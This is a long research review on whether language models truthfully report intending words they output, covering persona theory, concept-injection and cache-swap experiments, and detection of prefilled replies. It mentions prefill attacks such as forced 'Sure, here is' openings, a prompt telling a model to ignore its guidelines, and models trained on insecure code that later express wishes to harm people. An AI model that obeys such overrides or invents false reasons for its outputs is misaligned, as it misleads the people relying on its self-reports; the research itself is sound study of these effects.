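Shanahan and colleagues describe how to get an assistant out of a base model without further training. A developer writes the opening of a script, with a short description of a helpful assistant, a few sample exchanges and a user's question, and the base model continues it with what such an assistant would plausibly say. They compare the model to an improvising actor because the character takes shape only as the conversation goes on. At any point many characters still fit the text, and each new word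 makes some of them less likely. In their view, the network has no voice of its own beneath these characters, so a statement like "I meant that" always comes from a character.

Marks and colleagues apply this idea to post-training, and credit it to earlier writers, including Janus and Shanahan. In their account, every training example is evidence about the Assistant. The model in effect infers what sort of character would give this answer to this question, and the Assistant becomes more like that character. Someone who hides security holes in code is more likely to be malicious, which would explain why a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests may later express a wish to harm people. The model doesn't change in this way if users in the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

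Suppose the training examples show an assistant answering "why?" with a clear reason, and the people who compare answers prefer such replies. The character who best fits this evidence is someone who knows the reasons for their choices. When a user asks why the model used a word that the sampler drew, the model continues as that character and supplies a reason.

Most of the characters in the training text are human, and the Assistant sometimes inherits human details. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer, and that OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. A model can make up the Assistant's reason for saying "coast" in the same way.

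In one of their examples, however, the Assistant backs down. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two versions of the Assistant, one who says "no" to simple arithmetic questions because they look like tricks, and one who is knowledgeable. A character rewarded only for consistency would have defended the "No". Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains.

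### How the assistant learns to say "I"

A model can't claim an intention until it writes as a particular speaker. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how this develops in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish a copy of the network from each stage of training. The study used a small version with about a billion parameters. Šekrst gave each copy ten statements about inner life in five framings, such as a plain question or a story about a chatbot, and collected 1,250 continuations per copy.

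The final base model wrote in the first person as an AI in 1.8% of continuations, compared with 31.1% after SFT and 33.5% after DPO. The base models did write about AI in the third person, with phrases such as "the chatbot replied" in 29% of their continuations. They wrote "I" as an AI mostly in the story framing, which accounted for 74% of cases.

The training text for the two stages differs in the same way. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a collection of text close to the one used for OLMo 2's pretraining, and 2,664 times per billion in the SFT examples. This supports the first step of the persona explanation, since imitation training taught the model to speak as an AI assistant.

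The resulting character was not very stable. When Šekrst asked the finished model "Are you conscious?", it answered no in 23 of 25 replies. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. If a character changes this easily, it is more likely to justify an odd word because the question invites a justification than to stay consistent with a fixed self. Larger assistants have had far more post-training, and their characters may be steadier.

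### Thoughts that nobody injected

Researchers have compared in more detail how base and post-trained models detect injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which the model is told in the prompt that a researcher will inject a thought about some word in half of the trials. The model is then asked whether it detects an injected thought, and a second language model judges whether it answered yes.

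The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection. Below the highest injection strength, it reported one in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. The post-trained version never reported an injected thought when there was none, and it reported one in about 38% of trials with an injection at the standard strength.

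Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* had already reported the same pattern. The base models had a fairly high false positive rate, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted false positives from correct identifications. The production versions of Claude gave no false positives in 100 trials.

These results count against the strongest version of the persona explanation, in which post-training creates the habit of making unfounded claims about oneself, because the base models already made such claims. But the 42.3% may overstate how much base Gemma confabulates. According to the prompt, half the trials contain an injection, so a model that predicts the transcript of such an experiment should expect a "yes" about half the time. On this reading, the base model was making a fairly good prediction of how the text would continue. The researchers also used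 a prompt that put the rate at 20%, but the results they reported for it were from post-trained models. Running that prompt on the base model would show whether its false positives fall with the stated rate.

The same researchers tested each published stage of OLMo-3.1-32B, a larger and newer relative of the model Šekrst studied. They measured discrimination, the rate of "yes" answers with an injection minus the rate without one. The base model had many false positives. After SFT, discrimination was −11.5 points, meaning the model claimed an injected thought more often when there was none. After DPO, it was +9.8 points, and false positives had almost disappeared.

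A negative score could mean that the model sensed the injections and denied them, but it could also come from incoherent replies. A strong injection can make a reply incoherent, and the judge counted incoherent replies as "no", which would lower the rate of "yes" answers in trials with strong injections.

For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)) ] )

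where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

To find out which part of this matters, the researchers took the SFT version of OLMo and trained it in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs:

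| Further training | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO, with the two answers swapped at random in about half the pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO, with the two answers swapped in every pair | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Imitation of the rejected answers | −16.2 |

In the randomly swapped condition, the model was trained on the same answers with the same formula but couldn't learn which answers were better, and discrimination fell to about zero. The imitation results show that training on good answers alone was not enough either. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. DPO gave +7.8 with only mathematics pairs, +14.9 with only multilingual pairs, and +11.5 with everything except safety data. The model therefore doesn't seem to have picked up the skill from examples of AIs discussing their inner states. The researchers did not identify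 the cause, but perhaps people tend to prefer true answers, and the model learned to be more careful about what it asserts.

The gains were also small. The official DPO version of OLMo both detected an injection and named the right word in only 3.5% of injection trials. The researchers' own DPO training of base Gemma reached at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model, so Google's post-training must contribute something that this short training did not.

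### Which character is speaking

If post-training makes the Assistant careful about such claims, other characters played by the same network might be less careful. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests the post-trained Gemma in several formats. The model still gave no false positives without the chat formatting, without the speakers' names, or when the "user" was asked to do the detecting, although it also noticed fewer real injections. It confabulated again when asked to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, and when the prompt presented a researcher named Alice questioning an AI named Bob.

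This fits the idea that post-training mainly refines one character and leaves the others unchanged. But the type of text may also matter. A scene where a researcher asks an AI about an injected thought is more interesting if the AI finds one, so a model that writes good fiction will tend to write that it does. The network was the same in every format, and its false claims depended on the kind of text it was writing.

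Changing the character's manner by training had a large effect too. The researchers gave five finished models about 1,000 preference pairs each, with a different quality preferred in each set:

- When the preferred replies expressed feelings such as surprise, awe or delight and the rejected ones were flat, the models reported more injected thoughts, but false positives rose steeply.
- When the preferred replies were tentative and the rejected ones firm, detection didn't improve.
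- When the preferred replies affirmed having inner states, or something that works like them, and the rejected ones denied it, most models detected more real injections, and false positives stayed near zero.

The result for emotional replies is the most useful for the persona explanation, because the model began to report events that had not happened after researchers changed the character's style. The examples had taught the network nothing false about its own workings, but a lively character is more likely to say that it noticed something.

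Lindsey's comparison of Claude variants supports this. Anthropic also trains "helpful-only" versions from the same base models, using post-training that discourages refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these versions had high false positive rates. Claude Opus 4's helpful-only version most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant" when nothing had been injected. Others, including the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 3, reported injections significantly more often when there was one than when there was not. Post-training can therefore make unfounded self-reports more or less common, depending on which traits it rewards.

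### More confidence in its own words

The persona explanation also assumes that a post-trained model treats the Assistant's words as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey distinguish simulating many characters from what they call enaction, in which the model has come to treat its outputs as its own actions. They argue that the Assistant may stop being one character among many because post-training typically trains only the Assistant's turns and often rewards results instead of accurate prediction.

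They looked for signs of this in the model's confidence, which they measured with entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and higher the more evenly it spreads its predictions. The earlier example with probabilities of 51%, 42% and 7% has an entropy of about 0.89. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text. An entropy of 1.74 is what a model would have if it were choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens, while at 0.02 it is almost certain.

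Web text differs from chat answers in more than authorship. A fairer comparison is the one mentioned earlier, in which five models answered the same 20 questions and post-trained models were more confident when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers. When the base version of Llama read the same texts, its confidence did not differ in this way between the post-trained Llama's answers and those of the other models. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion.

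They then followed OLMo-3 32B through its training, comparing each stage's entropy on its own text with its entropy on text by other models:

| Stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn, or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No gap | No gap |
| SFT | More confident in its own text | Less confident in its own text |
| DPO | More confident in its own text | More confident in its own text |
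| Reinforcement learning | Gap somewhat wider | Gap wider still |

At the SFT stage, the model was more confident in its own words only when the format labeled the speaker as the assistant. The persona explanation predicts this, since the effect appeared in the one role the developers had trained. After DPO, the effect appeared even without the label.

To separate the character's effect from the network's, the researchers told all five models to write and read as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model was still most confident in its own text. Within Llama, entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest when that character was the default Assistant. So the effect comes partly from the network, whichever character it plays, and partly from the Assistant character.

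This confidence may help explain why Gemma 3 12B kept an answer that was visible in its context, but it isn't the same as a tendency to defend earlier output. Low entropy means only that the model assigns most of the probability to one continuation. After an odd word, that continuation can be either an apology or a justification.

Base models do react to surprising words. Asvin G. and Lindsey took fixed pieces of text, added one more word chosen from different points in the model's ranking, and measured how the entropy changed. They fitted the results with

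ΔH / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

where H is the entropy before the added word, ΔH the change in entropy, S the surprisal of the word, and a and β are fitted numbers. In the three-token example, the top token has a surprisal of 0.67, a little below the entropy of 0.89, so (S − H)/H is −0.25. For the third token it is +2.0. With a positive a, an unlikely word makes the model less certain about what follows, and a likely word makes it more certain.

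The value of a was similar for both models reading web text and for the post-trained model starting a chat answer, so the two models were about equally sensitive to an unexpected word. However, β was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative at the start of the chat answer. There, the post-trained model became more certain as it settled into an answer, even when the word was exactly as surprising as expected.

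### Settling on a topic

The post-trained Llama also kept to fewer topics than its base version on all eight of the open requests described earlier, such as "think of a food". Post-training thus moves part of the decision from the sampler to the network, as it did with Ansari's random numbers. This makes a statement like "I was going to talk about haggis" more likely to be true when it comes from a post-trained model than when it comes from its base model.

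Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested what happens when someone else picks the topic. They started the answer with "Haggis is", once after a request to describe haggis and once after the open request to think of a food. The post-trained model was less certain of its continuation after the open request, when the opening would often have clashed with the food it was about to name. The base model was more certain after the open request. They suggest that it had no particular food in mind and that the opening simply narrowed its options. (One sentence in their paper gives these results the other way round, but the abstract and the figure caption agree on this version.)

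Post-training probably doesn't create the ability to look ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two small tests. In one, the model had to choose "a" or "an" to suit a word it had not yet written. In the other, it had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a later number. The base models did slightly better on the first test, and the post-trained models did much better on the second, which involved arithmetic. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to training data, because post-training had focused on mathematics. A base model can therefore prepare for a coming word, but when a request is open-ended, it gives more of the possible answers a real chance than a post-trained model does.

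### How much of the assistant is already in a base model

All these comparisons assume that a base model has no assistant persona, which is doubtful for recent models because the internet now contains many chatbot conversations. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' outputs can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example.

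By Šekrst's counts, "as an AI language model" appears about 700 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens (0.28 per billion) and about 1,700 times in only 0.65 billion tokens of SFT examples. Pretraining text may therefore contain hundreds of chatbot replies and still have little effect on how a model speaks by default. The base OLMo 2 already spoke as an AI occasionally after training on 147 billion tokens, and did so no more often after 4 trillion. Larger models may learn more from rare examples, and newer datasets probably contain more of them.

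This contamination would bias the results in different directions. Chatbots often deny having thoughts or feelings, so their transcripts should make a base model less likely to report an injected thought, but base Gemma still reported injected thoughts in 42.3% of trials. For confidence and topics, a base model trained on many chatbot answers should look more like a post-trained one, so the true effect of post-training could be larger than the measured gap. Chatbots both justify their words and apologise for them, so their transcripts could make a base model either more or less likely to describe its outputs as intentional.

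The prompt can also introduce a persona. In the injected-thought test, the base Gemma read a conversation labeled "User:" and "Assistant:", so it was writing the assistant's part. Lu and colleagues, as described by Marks and colleagues, found an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal states, a direction that separates the Assistant from characters unlike it. The same direction exists in the base versions, where it seems to represent assistant-like human characters. A single label might be enough to make a base model write as such a character, perhaps one too obliging to tell a researcher that the experiment had failed.

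Format can matter as much as training. When Šekrst gave the post-trained OLMo 2 models plain text without the usual chat markers, the share of continuations in which they spoke as an AI fell from 31–34% to 5–7%, much closer to the base model's 1.8%. For Gemma, though, format doesn't explain the difference in false positives. The post-trained version made none even when given plain text with user and assistant roles, a format close to the one the base version read.

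### No direct test on base models

Tests with injected thoughts and measurements of entropy give only indirect evidence of what a model says about a sampled word. A model that wrongly reports an injected thought is inventing an inner event, as it does when it invents an intention, but it could do well on one task and badly on the other. Post-trained models might make fewer false claims about injected thoughts because they have learned to deny having thoughts. A model with that habit would correctly deny that it meant to write an inserted word, but it might also deny meaning to write a word to which it had given a probability of 99%. Entropy is even less direct evidence, since measuring it doesn't involve any report from the model.

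No published experiment seems to have asked a base model and its post-trained version to explain the same sampled word, though researchers already have most of what they would need to run one. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) provides a way to score the answers. A second language model reads an assistant's reply about whether it meant an output, and labels the reply "yes" if the assistant claimed to have intended the output and "no" if it apologised or called it an accident. The outputs include openings that the researchers forced on the model, such as "Sure, here is". Lindsey asked Claude models much the same question about a single random word, and then used concept injection to change their answers, but the base-model result comes from a separate test, the injected-thought test.

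Researchers could test the two explanations directly by applying that scoring to each stage of OLMo, using words sampled from near-ties and recording the probabilities. The training-text explanation predicts similar rates of "I meant that" at every stage, while the persona explanation predicts a rise after SFT or DPO. Existing results suggest that these claims might instead become rarer after DPO, at least for a character trained to be careful.

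The prompt for the base model would be hard to write. If the speaker in the text is a person named Anna, "I said the coast because I love the sea" is a good continuation, and the base model has made no mistake. The reason is false only if the text presents the speaker as a language model, but that description may elicit the assistant persona that the base model was supposed to lack. Researchers could compare several descriptions of the speaker, from a human guest on a radio show to an unnamed text generator, and measure how the rate of claimed intentions changes at each stage of training.

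## Interventions on the model's internal state

Changing a model's training or prompt changes many things at once. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead keep the conversation identical and alter the network's state while it runs. If the model's account of an odd word then changes, the text cannot have caused the change.

These experiments need a little more detail about the network. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer the token's state is a long list of numbers, its activations. A later token can draw on earlier ones through a step known as attention. Leaving out a scaling constant, it works like this:

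output = Σ_i w_i v_i, where w_i ∝ exp(q · k_i)

The current token supplies the query q, and each earlier token i supplies a key k_i and a value v_i. The better k_i matches q, the more v_i contributes to the result at the current token. In practice, systems store the keys and values between steps in a cache. They hold some of what the network computed as it processed each token, which can include its prediction of what comes next.

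### Making "bread" look intended

The main experiment of this kind comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A user asks Claude to immediately say what word it thinks of when it reads a line such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." The experimenter writes Claude's one-word reply for it, for instance "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually calls the word an accident.

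Lindsey then repeated the conversation with concept injection. To find a pattern that stands for bread, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The pattern v is then added to the activations h at one layer:

v = a(bread) − a(average)

h′ = h + s · v

The strength s ranged from 1 to 16. The injection covered only the line about the painting, which comes before the forced word. With the injection, Claude said more often that it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, the reason was plausible enough for Claude Opus 4.1 to state it confidently. In the "bread" example, the same model began giving a reason and then backed away from it, apparently because the reason was so strange.

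The full experiment used 50 random pairs of a line and a word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read up to 20 tokens of each reply and judged whether Claude had claimed to intend the word. The apology rate is the share of replies in which Claude did not make this claim. If Claude made the claim and then retracted it, the reply did not count as an apology.

Three checks accompanied the main result:

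- Lindsey injected the pattern for some other random word. The fall in apologies depended on a match between the injected concept and the forced word, so a mere disturbance doesn't explain it.
- Lindsey injected the matching pattern later, while Claude read the question about whether it had meant the word. This had no similar effect.
- Lindsey measured whether Claude could still copy out the original line, in case the injection had simply blotted out the text.

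In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway through the network. Apology rates fell most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and fell less in many of the other Claude models. The smaller falls may be due to chance, because the comparison uses each model's best result over all layers and injection strengths. If the true apology rate is 80%, a sample of 50 will typically be off by about 6 points, so the lowest rate among many such samples will look like a fall even when the injection does nothing. Lindsey partly offset this by measuring each fall from the lower of the two control rates.

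Claude's usual answer isn't quite right either. The experimenter wrote "bread", so it was no more Claude's accident than "rowboat" was Qwen's. Both options in the question assume that Claude said the word, so the experiment measures claims of intention but not whether Claude realised that someone else had written its reply.

### What the injection changed

The injection changed the model's answer even though the text stayed the same. A model that inferred its intentions only from the text should have given the same answer with and without the injection, so the account of intentions in the theory of Ortega and colleagues, as extended earlier to stated reasons, is incomplete for these models. The assistant persona and the lack of a concept of sampling can't explain the change either, because the injection added neither a new character nor information about sampling.

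Lindsey describes two ways in which Claude might judge whether it intended a word. It could work out from the text what it would have said, or it could consult a stored representation of what it had been about to say. It could also combine the two in many ways. The injected pattern came from a state in which Claude was about to talk about bread, so Claude could mistake it for a plan to say "bread".

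The result could also have an explanation that doesn't involve a plan. Injecting the concept of bread while Claude reads a line about a painting may make the line seem partly about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible word to think of. Claude would then be judging the word against a distorted reading of the line. The copying check doesn't rule this out, because Claude might copy the line correctly and still misread it. Lindsey suggests that copying may rely on attention in early layers, where the exact words are still available, while the distortion would occur in later layers.

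A result about layers complicates both readings. In another experiment, Lindsey used the same opening request but let Claude answer freely while injecting an unrelated concept. Opus 4.1 was best able to name the injected word and still copy the line when the injection came about two thirds of the way through the network. Yet an injection at that layer did not make it accept a forced word as its own. So Claude could be inclined to say "bread" and still disown the word when someone else wrote it. When judging whether a word was its own, Claude seems to consult a record from the middle of the network, which normally matches what it is likely to say but can differ.

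### Swapping the stored request

Asvin G. and Lindsey altered the cache itself. They told Llama 3.1 70B there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer a request, check its answer for signs of this, and end with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

The requests came in pairs, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The two had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the keys and values stored for one request with those from the other. They did not touch the answer. The experiment ran in two directions:

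| | Causing a false alarm | Hiding a real prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Request the model read | "Think of a food" | "Think of a food" |
| Start of the answer | The model's own | "Haggis is", written by the researchers |
| Request swapped into the cache | "Describe haggis" | "Describe haggis" |
| Verdict without the swap | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Verdict with the swap | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

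The swap caused false alarms in all eight subject areas, which included sports, philosophers and inventions. This count is generous, because the researchers tried different starting points for the swap and counted an area if any of them worked. Starting at the first token of the answer worked in five of the eight. They tested the other direction in the five areas where the model reliably detected a prefilled opening of 4 to 15 tokens. Before the swap, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, that probability was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

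The result in which the intervention hid a real prefill is more convincing. Almost any damage to the cache might make a model report a problem, but damage is unlikely to make it report confidently that nothing is wrong.

The swapped states, which Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret as the model's stored intent, also contain the request. After the swap, that request is something close to "Describe haggis". An answer about haggis fits it and an answer about pizza doesn't, so a model could reach both verdicts by comparing the answer with the request, without having stored any plan.

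Their result before any swap is harder to explain that way. Haggis is a good answer to "think of a food", yet the model still detected the prefill. Its internal state may have favored another food, or the wording may have seemed out of place, because "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin. In a sample transcript without a prefill, the model was asked to think of a physics concept and began, "The concept I've chosen to explain is". Lindsey's injection partly avoids the problem of the altered question, since it adds a concept and leaves the user's words in place, so the two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone.

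The model's explanation of its verdict may be wrong. In another sample transcript, the model was asked to think of a colour, correctly reported a prefill, and said that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The instructions had told it to look for changes of style. But in the swapping experiment, the verdict flipped even though the style of the answer stayed exactly the same. Like the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study, a model can give a reason for its answer that isn't the one that led to it.

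### A signal of surprise

A simpler way to detect an inserted word would be by how unexpected it was, which networks do represent internally. Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted Llama's internal states by the surprisal of the token it had just read and averaged the states in each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low surprise to high. This signal affects what the model writes next, because its predictions became more spread out when the researchers pushed its state towards the high end of the curve and narrower when they pushed it towards the low end.

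Base models also respond to surprising tokens, and the effect accumulates over a text. When the base version of Llama sampled text at a temperature of 1, the spread of its predictions stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures the spread shrank as unsurprising tokens accumulated, and at a high temperature it grew. The spread of the model's predictions therefore comes to reflect the sampling temperature, even without any conversation about temperature.

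The post-trained model also represents surprise differently depending on who wrote the text. The researchers gave it conversations in the same format, with the assistant's turns written either by the model itself or by a small Qwen model. The directions that encoded surprise in the two cases were almost at right angles. The network's state therefore seems to contain information about authorship, whether or not the model can report it.

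The model's spoken verdict doesn't appear to use its internal encoding of surprise or of the spread of its predictions. The researchers measured how the cache swap changed the output of attention at each layer, then split that change into the part along the directions that encode these two quantities and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder had the same effect as the full swap.

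This method can miss a signal stored in directions that the researchers did not find, but the timing of the swap provides separate evidence. The swap still worked when it began after the answer was complete, just as the model started to check for signs of a prefill. By then the model had already recorded how surprising each word of the answer was, and the swap did not change those records. Swapping one way changed the verdict to "not prefilled" even though the surprise at "Haggis" was still recorded. Swapping the other way changed it to "prefilled" even though the model's own words had not been surprising. The success of the late swap also suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it is about to report.

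If this holds for other models, it helps explain why swapped words raised surprisal in all of Cetoli's models but few of their answers mentioned them. Nobody had asked those models whether they meant to use the odd word. However, the evidence that surprise and self-report are separate comes from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is much less capable than the systems most people use in late 2026.

### A fourth explanation: the word fits

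These results suggest a fourth explanation. When someone asks whether it meant a word, the model may check whether the word fits a record of what it was likely to say, and then say that it meant the word if it fits or call it an accident if it doesn't. Neither Lindsey nor Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this on sampled words, so for those words the explanation is an inference.

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads might use the word as the query and the earlier expectation as the key, and respond strongly when the two match, but did not locate such heads in Claude. Lindsey also suggests that a model might have this mechanism because judging whether the last token was likely helps it predict the next one, and because noticing prefills helps an assistant resist users who insert words into its responses.

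A check of this kind would be good at catching insertions and useless for recognising chance. Suppose that an intruder would pick any of N words with equal probability, and let p(w) be the probability that the model gave a word before it appeared. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the word is the model's own = N × p(w) × prior odds

With 10,000 possible insertions and even prior odds, this gives:

| Probability before the word appeared | Odds that it is the model's own | How the word came about |
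|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 to 1 | The model strongly favoured it |
| 50%, tied with another word | 5,000 to 1 | Chance settled the tie |
| 7% | 700 to 1 | Chance picked an outsider |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 100 | Someone probably inserted it |

In the first three rows, the model would be right to conclude that the word is its own. The mistake is to then infer that it chose the word deliberately. This inference causes little error when the word had a probability of 90%. But if "coast" and "hills" were tied, either word would be equally likely to pass the model's check that the word is its own, so passing doesn't explain why one appeared instead of the other.

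The model's record of its plans is the same whichever word the sampler draws, so a better memory for those plans would not help it here. But the record could show that the choice was open. Asvin G. and Lindsey could read from Llama's internal states how spread out its next prediction was. A model that used this information could truthfully answer, "It could have gone either way." Llama, however, seems mostly not to use it. When the researchers pushed Llama's state across the whole range of this measure, from 0 to 0.93, the actual spread of its predictions changed by only 0.04 in chats.

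The check would determine only whether the model claims to have meant the word, not what reason it gives. When the injection made Claude accept a forced word, Claude still had to say why the word had come to mind, and the injected pattern didn't contain a reason. The reason could come from human explanations in the training text, from the assistant persona, or from both.

Gemma 3 27B's behaviour doesn't fit this account, because it described itself as being playful even though it had given "scarf" almost no probability. Gemma may have made the remark unprompted, without running the check, but that would need its own test.

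Results from Wang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a reliable check. They inserted opinions that models would rarely have expressed, so a reliable check should have caught nearly all of them. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35%, depending on where the text was inserted, although it never disowned its own text in this test. With the most effective prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. So the model often had the information it needed, but an ordinary question didn't elicit it.

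Their results also suggest that, for longer passages, a model's judgement of whether it wrote the text may depend more on whether the style fits than on whether the content does. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models disowned it much more often but were hardly more likely to return to their usual opinion. By contrast, when the inserted opinion disagreed with the model's own, the odds of a return to the usual opinion rose by a factor of 6.5 to 32 across eight models. The odds of recognising the insertion rose much less, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7 in three of the four models that could recognise insertions at all.

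### What would refute it

The most direct test uses sampled words whose probabilities the experimenter has recorded. The words should look equally sensible to a reader, so that they differ only in the probability the model gave them. If a word's fit with the model's predictions affects whether the model claims it as intended, the model should output "I meant that" more often for a word with a probability of 50% than for one with 0.01%. Finding the same rate at every probability would refute the explanation.

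A model could also refute this explanation by regularly saying that ties could have gone either way, while saying that it meant the words it had strongly favoured. It would then be using information about how open the choice was, and passing the check would no longer be enough for it to claim that it meant a word.

In Lindsey's experiment, the forced word was always presented as Claude's own. In a third test, the experimenter could attribute "bread" to another AI, inject the concept as before, and ask Claude whether the other AI had meant to say it. If the injection made Claude as willing to say yes as it was about its own word, then it would have changed Claude's view of what suits the line. That would remove most of the support for the idea that Claude checks a record of its own expectations.

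### Detecting something without knowing what

Most criticism of concept injection concerns the injected-thought test. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald ran this test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable replies but named the right concept in 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

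Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of those cases it said "apple". Its other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is, and then fill in a likely answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

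Further experiments distinguished noticing an injected concept from naming it. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its reply, Qwen noticed the injection about as often as before but named the right concept much less often at the later layers. They also replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread", which was out of place in the conversation. This word never led a model to report an injected thought when there was no injection, but when there was one, it helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection.

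Some of the noticing may only be a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report that it had received one itself. At one of the layers where it reported its own injections more often, an injection also led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injected thoughts of its own more often at that layer than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald accept that it has some ability to introspect.

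Their argument applies only partly to the "bread" experiment, which they did not repeat. A general sense that something was wrong, whatever the injected content, can't explain why injecting the pattern for "bread" made Claude accept the word when injecting the pattern for another word did not. If anything, it should have made Claude disown the word more often. So the match between word and pattern must have affected Claude's answer. Their criticism does apply to the reasons Claude gave afterwards, which may have had as little to do with the injection as "apple" did.

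Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an injected concept leaves a lasting trace in the cache, and that Qwen could use this trace to pick the concept out of a list after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald object that a trace can make a word more likely without the model recognising where the trace came from. Another result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study supports this caution. When the prompt included a poetic document, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% with no injection, and the injection lowered that probability, so the answer depended on the model's internal state but changed in the wrong direction.

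### Thoughts that came from the prompt

Singh and colleagues ask what a model has noticed when it reports an injected thought. In the usual test, the model's state is unusual in the trials where a researcher has altered its activations and normal in the rest, so a correct answer can't show whether it detected the alteration or just the unusual state. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which nobody alters the activations but the prompt presses a concept on the model, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept.

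Gemma 3 27B never reported an injected thought in ordinary trials. It reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of gaslight trials. This comparison is a little unfair, because the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had not, and a prompt full of one idea does plant a thought in some sense. In a second version, the model could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of that version, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

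| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected a thought" | "Manipulated the prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pressed the concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, Llama usually detected that something had happened, but it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. None of the models that passed the simpler test could reliably distinguish the two causes.

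Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they accept that the injection test involves privileged access, since nothing in the text reveals an injection. But they see no evidence that a model represents its own states as states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network got too large, and it would often be right without observing itself in any interesting sense. Lindsey likewise says that the experiments do not directly demonstrate that a model represents its own states as states.

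The fit-checking explanation holds up against this criticism because it doesn't require the model to have any idea of itself as a speaker with plans. A match between a word and an earlier state could raise the probability of "Yes, I meant to say that" by a rule as simple as the one Singh and colleagues describe.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which builds on Lindsey's method, offers two refinements that would help here. First, it compares an injection with another disturbance that has an equal impact on the model. Lindsey's random-word control used the same kind of pattern, but two patterns of the same strength can disturb a model by different amounts. Second, it gives an upper limit on the difference instead of reporting that no significant difference was found.

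The gaslight condition also suggests a version of the "bread" experiment that needs no access to a model's internals. The experimenter could emphasize bread in the prompt before the line about the painting, then force the reply "bread". If the model checks only whether the word fits its internal state, it should claim the word about as readily as it did after an injection, because that check doesn't depend on how the state arose.
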